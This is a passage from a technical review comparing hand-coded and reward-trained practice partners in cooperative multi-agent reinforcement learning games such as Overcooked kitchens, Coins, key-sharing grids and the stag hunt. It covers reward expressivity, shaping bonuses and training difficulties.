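Once the network can follow both goals, a new partner may need only a small code edit. Changing "two" to "three" produces the more suspicious bot that Agapiou and colleagues use in other tests. Replacing the condition with a timer produces a bot that alternates between cleaning and eating every 200 timesteps. Neither change requires training a new network.

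Hand-coding also suits partners that retaliate. In the game Coins, two players collect coins of two colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. One hand-coded bot takes only its own colour until its opponent has taken three coins of the bot's colour within 150 timesteps. It then takes coins of any colour for the next 150 timesteps. A harsher bot retaliates for 100 timesteps after a single such coin. These rules need only a counter and a timer in code, and the two bots differ only in their settings. To learn the same behaviour from a reward, a network would have to learn to count the coins its opponent takes, remember the count, and eventually stop retaliating.

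This partly answers the earlier objection that scripts don't adapt, since adding a reaction costs little once the underlying skills exist.

### Checking the bots and finding cheaper ones

Training bots by reward still required human judgement in Melting Pot. Leibo and colleagues had to choose each bot's training partners, since the bot would later meet agents it had never seen. In a rock-paper-scissors game, they trained specialists in each move alongside bots that played only for the game's score, so that the specialists would meet behaviour like that of the agents under test.

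As a final quality check, the team had each candidate play 10 to 30 games with a fixed set of other bots, some familiar and some not. They rejected any candidate that didn't pursue the intended event, which meant its training run was wasted.

Agapiou and colleagues also got some partners with little extra work. For two of the cooking kitchens, they describe a skilled chef trained by reinforcement learning, a less skilled chef saved earlier in the same training, and a chef that never moves. The less skilled chef needs no additional training, and the motionless one needs almost no code. For a berry-planting game, they searched a larger set of trained bots for those that happened to plant more green berries, so they didn't need a special reward for doing so. Training a cook by reward can also involve adding shaping rewards, which takes more work.

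By the second version, the suite had grown to more than 50 games and 250 tests. This is good evidence that the process scales, and to that extent it supports Wang and colleagues' rating. But the process combined rewards, scripts and human checks, and nobody built the same bots entirely by hand for comparison.

### Moving to a new kitchen or recipe

When a designer moves to a new map, a written reward may carry over unchanged, but the trained partner usually doesn't. Leibo and colleagues point out that a policy made for one of their games can't play another, because the observations and available actions can differ. Wang and colleagues had to train new candidates for each of their nine kitchens. Their partners are easy to extend in that people have little to rewrite, but most of the computation has to be repeated.

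A script can work on a new map without any training if it refers to "the nearest pot" rather than a fixed position. Yu and colleagues used only six kinds of script for the ten pairings in their tests. The script that leaves onions on counters and the one that fills pots with tomatoes each appear in two kitchens. The "weak" rating therefore seems too harsh for new maps of the same game.

Scripts have more trouble when the map changes how a job must be done. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a counter separates the chefs, with the ingredients and dishes on one side and the pots and serving area on the other. A script that tells a chef to carry onions to the pot will fail because the chef can't reach the pot. The programmer must add a rule for leaving onions on the shared counter. A chef that trains in this kitchen can learn the handover without that rule, because it still earns the task reward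 when its teammate serves a soup. The scripted pair in *DuoCook* had no such adjustments and failed on several maps.

A new recipe can require changes to either kind of partner. Wang and colleagues added tomatoes to two existing kitchens and allowed five kinds of soup, including mixtures. Their published list of events has one for taking an onion from its dispenser but none for taking a tomato, and a single event covers putting any ingredient in a pot. A designer could push a chef towards tomatoes indirectly by penalising it for taking onions. But rewarding a chef for using tomatoes without penalising it for using onions would require a new event and another training run.

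To script the tomato chef, the programmer might only have to replace "onion" with "tomato" in an existing program. Mixed soups take more thought. If a pot already holds two onions, the programmer has to decide whether the chef should add a tomato, wait for a third onion or use another pot. A trained agent learns what to do in such cases without explicit rules, though its behavior is not always what the designer would have chosen.

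### Larger teams and new kinds of game

Larger teams mainly increase the compute needed for reward-specified partners. In a two-player game, a partner's training also produces its best response. In football, a cooperator can meet several partners at once, and the ideal teammate for one combination may not suit another. ZSC-Eval therefore adds a training step to find best responses to combinations of partners.

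Wang and colleagues' method did extend to football, as they claim, but on a smaller scale than in the kitchens. They tested each football agent with only six partners, but these gave 168 combinations, or 1,680 games at ten games each. Because computing was limited, they also cut most training pools to nine partners, compared with 12 to 36 in the kitchens, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds instead of five.

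Scripts need no retraining for a larger team, but their rules may stop making sense. A rule written for two chefs, such as "do whatever job the other chef isn't doing," becomes ambiguous in a Melting Pot kitchen with nine. If every scripted chef follows it, several may rush to the same pot.

Changing the available actions has a more limited effect. In the cooking and foraging games that Teiletche and colleagues used, an agent picks one of six actions at each step, while in the landmark and predator games it can move in any direction across an open field. A reward for reaching the west landmark applies in either setting, though the partner has to train again. A programmer can keep the rule for choosing a destination and replace the routine for moving there.

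A designer has to start again for an entirely different game with either approach. None of the football events that Wang and colleagues chose has a counterpart in the cooking game. With PopGen, a language model can do some of this work, since it needs only a new description of the game to propose partners and write their programs. But Teiletche and colleagues also needed a fixed, hand-written teammate in each game to test the programs with. In the cooking game, they used a planning program that came with the software. In foraging, they used a simple script that walks to the nearest food and picks it up.

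Slow games are a problem for both approaches. Teiletche and colleagues generated behaviours for football and the StarCraft battle but didn't train cooperators there, because the games took too long to play. A hand-coded partner needs only a few test games, so its advantage over a partner that has to learn is even greater in a slow game. But the cooperator still has to learn by playing, and hand-coding its partner doesn't make the game run faster.

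### How the ranking depends on who writes the code

Wang and colleagues' ranking makes sense if a person writes every program. If each script takes an hour to write and test, 36 scripts take about a working week, while a computer could train agents on 36 rewards in 29 hours unattended. The totals are similar, but the training uses machine time instead of a programmer's. Rewards have a greater advantage for a pool of hundreds, or for a game as complicated as football. Hand-writing is better for a pool of four simple chefs, since the event detectors needed for rewards might alone take as long to write as the scripts if the game didn't already have them.

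When a language model writes the code, the program loses its main disadvantage. The model can write rewards too, but that saves little, because choosing a few weights never took much work and the 48 minutes of training are still needed. In PopGen's games, programs were also more likely than reward-trained partners to follow their descriptions, so a designer would have fewer failures to replace. For games of this kind, ZSC-Eval's ranking of the approaches by effort is therefore out of date. Wang and colleagues suggested using language models to write rewards, but didn't consider whether their ranking would hold if the models wrote policies instead.

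The reversal is less certain in games where playing well takes fine control or long practice. A language model may describe a cautious footballer in seconds but fail to write a policy that can keep the ball. In such games, Melting Pot's approach of training the physical skills and using code to choose between them looks sensible. A language model could also write that code, so each game would need one training run instead of one per partner.

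As partners become faster to write, checking them takes up a larger share of the total time. A cooking game of 400 timesteps lasts about a minute at the speed people play, so watching ten games with each of 36 partners takes a person six hours, whether the partners are trained or scripted. A language model can write all 36 programs in five minutes. A designer can reduce the checking time by having another model do most of the watching, as Teiletche and colleagues did.

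## When the reward does not single out the intended behaviour

Designers would need to check partners even if training always found a policy that earned the maximum reward. Many policies may earn that maximum, or the policy that earns it may not be the one the designer intended. There are also behaviours that no reward of the usual kind can single out.

### Rewards that many policies maximise

In the extreme case, a partner receives zero reward whatever it does, so every policy is optimal, including one that cooks well and one that blocks a doorway all game. This undercuts Lemma 5.1, in which Yu and colleagues show that any fixed policy b belongs to an equilibrium for some hidden reward. As stated in their main text, the lemma is almost trivial. If the hidden reward is zero and the teammate plays a best response to b, the teammate can't do better by changing policy, and neither can the partner,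 because every alternative also gives it zero. The same reward works for every b, so the lemma doesn't give a designer a way to obtain any particular policy.

Such rewards can turn up in practice. One of the 216 possible rewards in the onion-only kitchens is zero on every term, and a set of 36 random draws will include it about 15 percent of the time. Another 15 contain penalties but no positive terms, so a chef can earn the maximum of zero by standing still all game. On average, between two and three of the 36 draws give the chef no reason to do anything. Yu and colleagues used no shaping rewards when they trained these partners, so nothing else would have encouraged such a chef to cook.

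Their appendix proves something stronger, because there each player also gets a bonus for varying its actions. Under a zero reward, the best policy is then to choose each of the six actions a sixth of the time, so zero no longer works for every b. The proof allows many rewards for the same policy, and the simplest works out as

R_hidden(s, x) = α log b(x | s),

where b(x | s) is the probability that the partner takes action x in state s, and α scales the bonus. Suppose a chef steps towards the tomatoes with probability 0.9 and takes each of the other five actions with probability 0.02. With α = 1, the rewards are −0.11 for the step and −3.91 for anything else. If the chef follows b, these penalties and the bonus cancel out on average in every state, so it gains nothing by planning ahead. Its best policy is b itself, whoever its teammate is. (The formula fails for a chef that never takes some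 action, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but a tiny probability for each action fixes this.)

This reward does single out b, but to write it, the designer needs the probability of every action in every state, which is the policy itself. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a simpler version for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, in which the agent gets 1 for taking that action and −1 for any other. A designer who can compute either reward has already hand-coded the policy and could just run it. The weighted sums of events that hidden-utility self-play uses are much easier to write, but they are not guaranteed to single out the intended behaviour.

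Theorem 5.1, the version for a whole population, assumes a rule that picks one equilibrium for each reward. Without the bonus for variety, that rule alone can determine which policy goes with each reward. For example, a designer could assign the first policy a constant reward of 0.001 per timestep, the second 0.002, and so on. Every policy is optimal under every constant reward, so the rule can pair each constant with any policy. The theorem then holds even though the rewards don't favour any behaviour. In practice the training algorithm makes the choice, and the theorem doesn't show that it will choose the policy the designer wants.

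The usual remedy is to keep the task reward in every partner's reward, as Wang and colleagues do in ZSC-Eval. A partner then gains whenever its teammate serves a soup, even if a penalty means it loses points for serving one itself. This rules out the zero reward, but many policies still tie for optimal because the task reward does not distinguish between, for example, walking clockwise and anticlockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen. Hand-coding avoids the problem because the programmer chooses the policy directly.

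### Different rewards for the same partner

One policy can also be optimal under many rewards. Standing still is optimal under 16 of the 216 rewards above. Doubling every weight in a reward never changes which policy is best. In the appendix proof, the designer can set the reward for the partner's most likely action in each state to any number, then adjust the other rewards so that the policy stays the same.

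This is why Yu and colleagues had to filter out duplicates after training. But the filter compares event counts, so it may wrongly treat two chefs that circle the kitchen in different directions as duplicates if they handle the same number of onions and dishes.

Two rewards that produce the same partner in one kitchen may produce different partners in another. Suppose one chef earns 10 points for placing any ingredient in a pot and another earns 10 points only for placing onions. The two rewards are identical in an onion-only kitchen but differ in one with tomatoes. A designer who discards one reward as a duplicate in the first kitchen may lose a useful partner in the second. For the same reason, a record of how people play in one kitchen doesn't show which reward would predict their play elsewhere.

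Hand-coding can still produce duplicates, since two different programs can behave alike. But a programmer normally starts with different behaviours in mind, and a duplicate wastes only the time spent writing it because no training run is needed.

### Points earned in the wrong way

Suppose a designer wants a chef that specialises in carrying onions, and adds 3 points to its reward each time it picks one up. The chef earns more by repeatedly putting an onion on a counter and picking it up again than by helping to make soup. Each cycle takes two timesteps, so a 400-timestep game allows about 200 cycles, worth 600 points. A pair that serves ten soups earns 200 points, or 290 if this chef also collects the bonus for all 30 onions.

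A smaller bonus would help only if it were very small. Suppose the teammate can serve five soups alone and the pair can serve ten together. With a bonus of w points, the chef receives 200 + 30w for helping and 100 + 200w for repeating the cycle. Helping gives the higher reward only if w is below about 0.59.

A bound on the weights is therefore useful only if it accounts for how often an event can happen. ZSC-Eval limits event weights to 20 in absolute value, which wouldn't stop this chef. Its weights for standing still are much smaller, at most 0.1, presumably because a chef can stand still at every timestep. At that maximum, a full game of standing still earns 40 points, as much as two soups. If the designer also cuts the task reward to a tenth, which ZSC-Eval allows, those 40 points equal twenty soups. The bound still limits the damage, since an event with weight w that happens n times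 contributes at most w × n.

A more direct remedy is to reward events that the partner can't undo and repeat. Both hidden-utility self-play and ZSC-Eval can reward taking an onion from the dispenser, but neither gives any weight to picking one up from a counter. This breaks the two-step cycle, though a chef could still collect points by covering the counters with onions. Yu and colleagues count a dish pickup as useful only if there are no dishes on the counters and the players have taken fewer dishes than there are soups cooking or ready. This stricter definition is harder to exploit, but it is close to a rule in a hand-coded policy.

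The tomato chef's reward of 10 points per tomato and −10 per onion has a less obvious flaw because mixed soups are worthless. The table shows what the chef earns from a pot that already holds some of its teammate's onions, depending on who adds the remaining ingredients.

| Onions in the pot | Chef adds tomatoes | Chef adds onions | Teammate adds onions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
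| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With one onion in the pot, the chef gets the same reward for ruining the soup as for letting its teammate finish it. With two onions in the pot, if the teammate has gone elsewhere, the chef gets the same reward for ruining the soup as for completing it. The chef's choice would then depend on small differences in walking and cooking time, which the designer did not intend.

A 10-point penalty for the placement that makes a soup worthless would break both ties in favour of the intended behaviour. But Yu and colleagues allowed only weights of 0 and 10 for that event, so no reward they drew could discourage it directly.

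The scripted tomato chef also ruins onion soups, because its rule is to put a tomato in any pot with room. A reader can see this in the script, and the programmer can fix it by adding "and no onions" to the rule. To notice the ties in the reward, someone would have to do the arithmetic or watch the trained chef.

For speeding up learning, there is a form of bonus that a partner can't exploit. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, describe a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. The designer gives each state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns a bonus of

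γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount per timestep. Suppose holding an onion has a potential of 3 and empty hands have a potential of 0. Picking up the onion earns 3γ, and putting it down on the next timestep costs 3. After discounting, the two cancel exactly. Such bonuses never change which policies are optimal, and Devlin and Kudenko later showed that they preserve the equilibria of games with several players. For the same reason, they can't give a partner a style. A bonus that turns an efficient onion cook into a tomato lover has to change the optimal policy, so it can't have this protection.

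Urgun and Gungor use a different safeguard. A language model writes bonus rewards for a pair of chefs, and they cap the size of each bonus, keep the task reward, and choose between the resulting policies by task reward alone. In Coordination Ring, the average number of deliveries per game rose from 0.15 with the task reward alone to 7.65 after two rounds. They didn't try choosing by total reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much exploitation the safeguard prevented. The safeguard is also better suited to training a high-scoring team than to training practice partners. Choosing partners by the number of soups they serve would reject a chef who refuses to deliver, even if the designer wanted one, so the designer has to check whether partners behave as intended instead.

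A partner's odd behaviour can come from poor training rather than an exploit. When Teiletche and colleagues paired cooperators from self-play pools with the chef that only fills the pot, the cooperators picked up 22 dishes per game and never scooped soup. This resembles the onion cycle, but the total reward, subtasks included, was only 12 points, so the dishes can't have earned even a point each. None of the 20 self-play policies served a noticeable share of soup either, although nine scooped it. Serving would have earned more, so poor training is a more likely explanation than a reward that favoured stopping early.

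### Events that nobody listed

Leaving aside discounting, a partner's total event reward is the sum over all events of each event's weight times the number of times it happens. If two behaviours cause the same events equally often, they earn the same total under every set of weights. So if no event records which pot a chef fills, no choice of weights can produce a chef that prefers the top pot. Drawing more weights at random doesn't help, because it only reweights the same events.

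The events in the onion-only kitchens record what a chef handles but not where. One script that Yu and colleagues wrote for Counter Circuit puts onions only on the middle counter, where a teammate on the other side can reach them. Their full list of events includes putting an onion on a counter but doesn't distinguish between counters, so even a reward that weighted this event couldn't favour the middle one.

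The obvious remedy is to add an event to the reward and train again, but the designer first has to realise that the event matters. ZSC-Eval partly addresses this by counting more events than it rewards. Putting things on counters and picking them up have zero weight in the reward, but Wang and colleagues still count these events when they measure how much the partners' best responses differ. In Coordination Ring, the partners they selected this way used the counters more often. The test set can therefore include a partner with a habit that nobody rewarded, if some partner happens to develop one. However, the designer still needs a way to detect the habit and can't ask for it directly.

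Both teams suggest automating reward design, either by learning the rewards or by using a language model. This could supply ideas the designer missed, but the rewards would still depend on what the game's code can detect.

A hand-coded policy doesn't need a list of events. If the program can read the positions of the pots, the programmer can add "use the top pot" with a small change to an existing rule. This makes unlisted behaviours easier to add, but the programmer still has to think of them.

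### Behaviours that a Markov reward can't single out

Adding events isn't always enough. The rewards so far are Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole courses of play. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures, and gave efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists.

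One example task has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose different actions in the two states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why a Markov reward cannot single out such policies. For any Markov reward, each state has its own list of best actions, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from those lists. Suppose a designer wants a chef that circles the kitchen in either direction but never turns back. If both directions are optimal, then both are on the list at every tile, so a chef that keeps changing direction is optimal too.

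A reward that doesn't single out the intended behaviour isn't a serious problem for a pool of partners, because the designer can write one reward for a chef who moves clockwise and another for a chef who moves anticlockwise. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several rewards used together can single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. But standard training maximises a single number, so using several rewards at once would need a different training method.

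Another example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Abel et al., 2022) matters more for partners. Two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches must earn the same total reward. If a tomato chef and its training teammate never leave a pot half full of onions, the chef's total doesn't depend on what it would do with one. A new partner may well leave such a pot, and then the chef's response matters. The remedy is to start some training games from unusual positions or to vary the teammate. A hand-coded script already has rules for such a pot, though they may be untested.

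Markov rewards also can't require randomness. No such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are equally good, any other mix of them is optimal too. The same applies to a chef that fills pots half the time and delivers soup the other half. Yu and colleagues wrote this chef as a script, where the programmer sets the probability directly. The bonus for varied actions removes this limit on rewards, which is why their proof can cover people who act partly at random.

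Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, they interpret a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. They prove that a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- The person can compare any two options.
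- The rankings are consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their order.
- No outcome is so good or bad that a small enough chance of it always outweighs everything else.

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same first step before two possible futures keeps their preference order and shrinks the difference between them by the factor γ.

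A chef that wants to share the serving equally breaks the fifth condition, because its preference between two futures depends on what came before. If it served the last soup, it prefers its teammate to serve the next one, and if its teammate served last, it prefers to serve. In Yu and colleagues' kitchens, the players observe the layout, the items, each other's positions, the orders and the time, but not who served which soup.

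The designer can fix this by adding a running tally to the state. The partner must also see the tally, because the practice partners in hidden-utility self-play have networks with no memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* describes a different extension, in which a second signal multiplies later rewards. Rewards could also depend on the whole history, but *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that this allows many more ways to connect rewards to preferences, so the designer has more to decide. A script can do the same with one variable that records who served last.

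The other conditions exclude some ordinary attitudes too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't represent goals that a person is unable to compare or trade off. For example, a cook with an allergy may refuse to touch onions whatever the benefit. With a penalty of 10 points per onion, the tomato chef would still add the third onion to a pot if nobody else was going to, because the soup is worth 20. In a game of limited length, a large enough penalty comes close to a ban. But a penalty at ZSC-Eval's limit of 20 points would only match the soup's value, so the bound that keeps partners reasonable also rules out strict refusals, which a script can produce by banning the action completely.

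A reward can, however, produce partners that adapt. The cooperator learns to adapt from the task reward and some shaping rewards, because it has a memory and trains with varied partners. A designer could train a practice partner the same way with its own hidden reward, though the training run would be much longer. Programs can also adapt, but the programmer or the language model has to specify each reaction. For example, a food-collecting program in PopGen takes account of its teammate's direction.

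People also make systematic mistakes. For example, someone may forget a soup after walking away from the pot. A designer could imitate the result by penalising the partner for collecting soup, but the trained partner would then avoid the soup even when standing next to it, whereas a forgetful person would pick it up on seeing it. ZSC-Eval includes less skilled partners, saved during training when they score about half as much as the finished versions. They make mistakes because they haven't finished learning, and these needn't resemble human mistakes. A programmer can code the forgetting directly, for instance by making the chef ignore any pot it hasn't been near for 30 timesteps, but must first know that people make this mistake.

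## When training does not reach the behaviour the reward describes

A partner can also behave badly when its reward is right, because training may stop well short of the policy that earns the most. A hand-coded policy can help a designer find out whether the reward or the training caused the problem. The designer scripts the intended behaviour, runs the script and the trained partner separately with the same teammate, and compares the total each earns under the partner's reward. If the script earns more, training missed a better policy. If the trained partner earns more, the reward favours something the designer didn't intend, like the chef that keeps picking up the same onion.

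### Both agents have to find the reward

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that an agent has already tried, and some rewards require two agents to try the right action at the same time. In Level-Based Foraging, for example, neither agent can pick up certain food alone, so both must try on the same timestep. Two untrained agents standing beside the food each choose one of six actions at random, so they succeed one time in 36. An agent that tries alone gets no reward, so its attempt is not reinforced. If each agent's attempts fall to 5 percent of timesteps, both try together on only one timestep in 400.

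Cooking requires a longer sequence of lucky actions. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, one chef has to leave three onions and a dish on the shared counter, and the other has to carry the onions to the pot, scoop the soup and serve it. Neither chef learns anything from the task reward until they have done all of this once. More training helps, but it takes a lot of computation. Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their benchmark agents for a billion timesteps, a hundred times as long as Yu and colleagues trained each preference partner. The small bonuses that Carroll and colleagues gave for placing an onion or scooping soup reduce the training needed, because each chef is rewarded for its own part of the job.

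The event weights that give a partner its style can have the same effect. A chef that earns 10 points per tomato gets useful feedback the first time it puts one in a pot. A chef that loses points for handling ingredients and gains them only for served soup can't learn that serving earns points until its teammate has learned to cook. Styles defined by penalties are therefore probably harder to train than styles defined by bonuses.

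An added reward can also train the wrong behaviour. Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, trained three marines in the combat game StarCraft to beat a scripted enemy team. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the agents earned it too rarely to learn a good policy. Agents trained on a helper reward for damage dealt got frequent feedback but no reward for staying alive, and they won about half their battles. Adding the two rewards together, with or without adjusted weights, gave the same result.

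Their remedy, called MATE, keeps the rewards apart. One policy learns from damage and another from winning. A controller, which learns only from wins, chooses between the two at each timestep. Both policies learn from all the games, so the policy trained to win can learn from games that the damage policy happened to win. MATE won close to 100 percent of its battles. An earlier method called IRAT did equally well, and the results come from a single map, so they are little evidence of which method is better. They do show that a flawed helper reward can be useful as long as it doesn't decide the final behaviour. A designer could train a practice partner this way by replacing the reward for winning with the partner's preference reward, but each partner would then need three policies instead of one.

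### When the helpful act goes unseen

Once agents have found a reward, the training algorithm has to identify which earlier actions led to it. Researchers call this credit assignment, and delaying the reward is enough to make it hard. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) trained 16 agents to travel through a crowded grid to a series of goals. Each step along an agent's planned route earned 0.01 points, but the agents received their points in a lump after every 10, 20 or 30 timesteps. The delay did not change how many points a given walk earned, yet the agents' total fell from 1,619 at 10 timesteps to 1,213 at 20 and 763 at 30.

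Learning the rewarded behaviour is harder still when one agent's reward depends on something another agent did out of sight. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small game to study this problem. Two agents move around a four-by-four grid, and each sees only the nine squares around it. Each has its own door, but there is only one key. Opening a door earns its owner 0.5 points, and if both doors are open within 150 timesteps, each agent earns 1 point more. An agent that keeps the key can therefore earn 0.5 at most, while one that opens its door and then drops the key can earn 1.5. But an agent that finds the key on the floor can't tell whether the other agent left it there.

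The reward clearly favours sharing the key, and an agent loses nothing by sharing it after opening its own door. Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine methods, ten times each, using 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. With all nine methods, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Several of the trained agents stopped dropping the key altogether, whereas a random agent drops it occasionally.

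A dropped key earns nothing unless the other agent knows how to use it. Early in training, the other agent seldom does, so the benefit of dropping the key is too weak to learn from. An agent that drops the key too early also loses its own 0.5 points. By the time the other agent can use the key, the first may have learned to keep it.

The researchers then gave four of the methods more information. Telling an agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key didn't help. Telling it its own last action helped only with the simplest method, a basic policy-gradient learner that raises the probability of actions that led to reward. Those agents opened both doors far more often than random ones, though results varied widely between runs. This suggests that the receiver's ignorance is only part of the problem, and that the giver also needs a record of having dropped the key before training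 can connect the drop with the reward that follows.

Malenfant and Richards also tried changing the reward for these agents:

- With an extra point for the first time an agent dropped the key after opening its door, they learned to share faster.
- With a penalty for every timestep an agent held the key after opening its door, they avoided the key altogether.
- With only the shared reward, they succeeded much less often, even though this reward describes the joint goal most directly.

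The penalty for holding the key is the clearest case of training producing the wrong behaviour despite a correct reward. The penalty was at least 0.5 points per timestep, so an agent that dropped the key at once would lose almost nothing and could still earn close to 1.5. But an agent that hadn't yet learned to drop it might hold it for 20 timesteps and lose 10 points or more. Agents first learned to avoid this loss by leaving the key alone.

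A programmer could write this partner in a few lines:

```
if my door is closed:
    find the key and open my door
else if holding the key:
    drop it and move away
```

The script needs a routine for searching the grid, but it doesn't have to learn that sharing increases reward. It also makes training easier for a learner paired with it. The script can already use a dropped key, so the learner is rewarded for sharing from the start.

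For designers who want to keep the reward-based method, Malenfant and Richards propose a change to the learning rule. They add a term based on the shared reward, scaled by how random the agent's choices are at the end of the game. Over 26,000 episodes, this "self-correction" gave steadier results than the basic method or a version with a bonus for varied actions. When they reversed the term's sign, the agents competed for the key, so the term affects cooperation and doesn't just reduce noise. Self-correction also worked more reliably than LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how the other is learning. It requires the designer to know which part of the reward is shared and which is the agent's own. This is easy for a preference partner, because the designer wrote the two parts separately. But the evidence comes from one small game, and nobody has yet used the method to make practice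 partners.

### Can each agent learn its own extra reward?

A designer could let each agent learn its own bonuses instead of choosing them by hand. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tested this in a game where three agents must spread out over three landmarks without bumping into each other. Each agent had a small second network that took the agent's observations and actions and produced an extra reward at every timestep. Akella compared these agents with independent learners that had no such network, and with agents trained centrally. In central training, a shared network takes in the state of the whole game and estimates how well things are going, but each agent still acts on its own observations after training.

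Each method ran for 5,000 episodes of 25 timesteps, with three random seeds. The agents with learned rewards averaged −24.20, the independent learners −23.19, and the centrally trained agents 1.92. Akella concludes that better reward learning can't make up for the lack of central coordination.

The large gap is hard to trust. The game's own reward consists of penalties for distance and collisions, so it can never be positive, and a score of 1.92 must include bonuses. Akella writes that all three methods received the same hand-made bonuses for approaching and covering landmarks, but the table of settings lists them only for the other two methods. The centrally trained agents also covered the fewest landmarks, 0.27 out of three, compared with 0.89 for the agents with learned rewards and 0.96 for the independent learners. Akella attributes this to clever positioning, but the distances are smallest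 when a team covers all three landmarks. It is more believable that the learned rewards didn't improve on independent learning, though even that result rests on one game and three seeds.

Abboud and Gal's results are evidence that the limit is not fundamental. Their reward network also reads only one agent's observation and action at a time, but it learns by comparing pairs of short stretches of play. It is trained to give a higher total to the stretch that earned more of the game's real reward. The agents then train on the network's reward alone, which gives them feedback at every step instead of every 20 steps. All the agents share one network, so it learns from all of their experience.

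Abboud and Gal prove that this replacement leaves each agent's best responses unchanged under two strict conditions. The game must have no randomness, and for each agent, with the others' policies fixed, the new reward must rank every possible course of play in the same order as the old one. A trained network will only approximate that ranking, so in practice the theorem gives some reason to expect the same best responses but does not guarantee them.

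With 16 independent learners and a delay of 20 timesteps, the total reward rose from 1,213 to 2,156. However, Abboud and Gal's figures imply that the whole team reached only about one goal every two games of 256 timesteps. The agents had learned to step back and forth over their routes, collecting points half the time. When the researchers made the agents explore more, the team reached about eight goals per game. On 50 new maps, these agents had 1.96 collisions per timestep, compared with 2.88 for agents without the learned reward. The lower collision rate is better evidence than the higher reward, but the researchers give goal counts only for their own method, so it is unclear whether it also reached more goals than the others.

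### Two learners and a stag

Even if two agents explore well and assign credit correctly, they may settle on the worse of two stable outcomes. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hare hunter always earns 3, and a hunter who hunts stag alone earns 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, because in either case neither hunter gains by switching alone.

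Suppose the other hunter joins the stag hunt with probability p. Hunting stag then earns 4p on average, which beats the 3 from hunting hare only if p is above 3/4. Two untrained agents that each choose at random have p = 1/2, so stag earns 2 and hare earns 3. Both shift towards hare, which makes stag an even worse choice, and they end up both hunting hare for 3 each instead of both hunting stag for 4 each.

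A designer can change this by adding a bonus of w for hunting stag, whether or not the other hunter joins. Stag is then the better choice when 4p + w > 3, which means p > (3 − w)/4.

| Bonus | Stag earns if the other joins | Stag earns if the other doesn't | Stag is better if the other joins with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | above 3/4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | above 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | above 1/4 |
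| 4 | 8 | 4 | of any size, even 0 |

With a bonus of 1, stag and hare have equal expected rewards for the untrained pair, and any larger bonus favours stag. Once both agents reliably hunt stag, the designer can remove the bonus and they will continue, since stag gives each a reward of 4 and hare gives 3. A temporary bonus can therefore determine which behaviour the agents learn without changing the final reward function.

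If a bonus above 3 stays in place, however, the partner prefers stag even when its teammate hunts only hares and the partner never catches anything. A designer may want such a partner. One of the scripted test partners that Teiletche and colleagues wrote for Predator-Prey chases only stags, so it scores only if its teammate joins in.

Bonuses between 1 and 3 make the partner's behaviour hard to predict. A partner trained with a bonus of 2, alongside a teammate that learned to hunt stag, will also hunt stag, so it looks like a partner that always hunts stag. But with a teammate that always hunts hares, it would earn 3 points for hunting hare and only 2 for hunting stag. Training never paired it with such a teammate, so the designer can't tell from the reward or the training games what it will do.

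This difficulty arises mostly in creating the partners. The designer freezes them once they are in the pool, so the cooperator no longer has to learn alongside partners that are also learning. If a scripted partner always hunts stag, p = 1 from the first game, and the cooperator only has to notice that its partner hunts stag.

### Bonuses that leave the equilibria alone

The potential-based bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which cancels out when a chef picks up an onion and puts it down again, also cancels over a whole game:

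Σ γᵗ[rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗrₜ − Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and nothing the agent does can change that. (In a game of fixed length, the designer also has to set the potential to zero at the end, or the last one won't cancel.)

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this to games with several learners. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the bonus changes an agent's total reward by the same amount whichever policy it follows, so its best responses stay the same. The equilibria therefore stay the same, however many agents receive a bonus.

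But the bonus can still change which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko show that it has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial estimate of how good each state is. An agent with a high initial estimate for some state will go there more often at first. In a simple enough game, a lone learner eventually corrects a bad estimate, so the error only slows its learning. With two learners, each one's early choices change what the other experiences, and the pair may have settled on a different equilibrium by the time their estimates are accurate.

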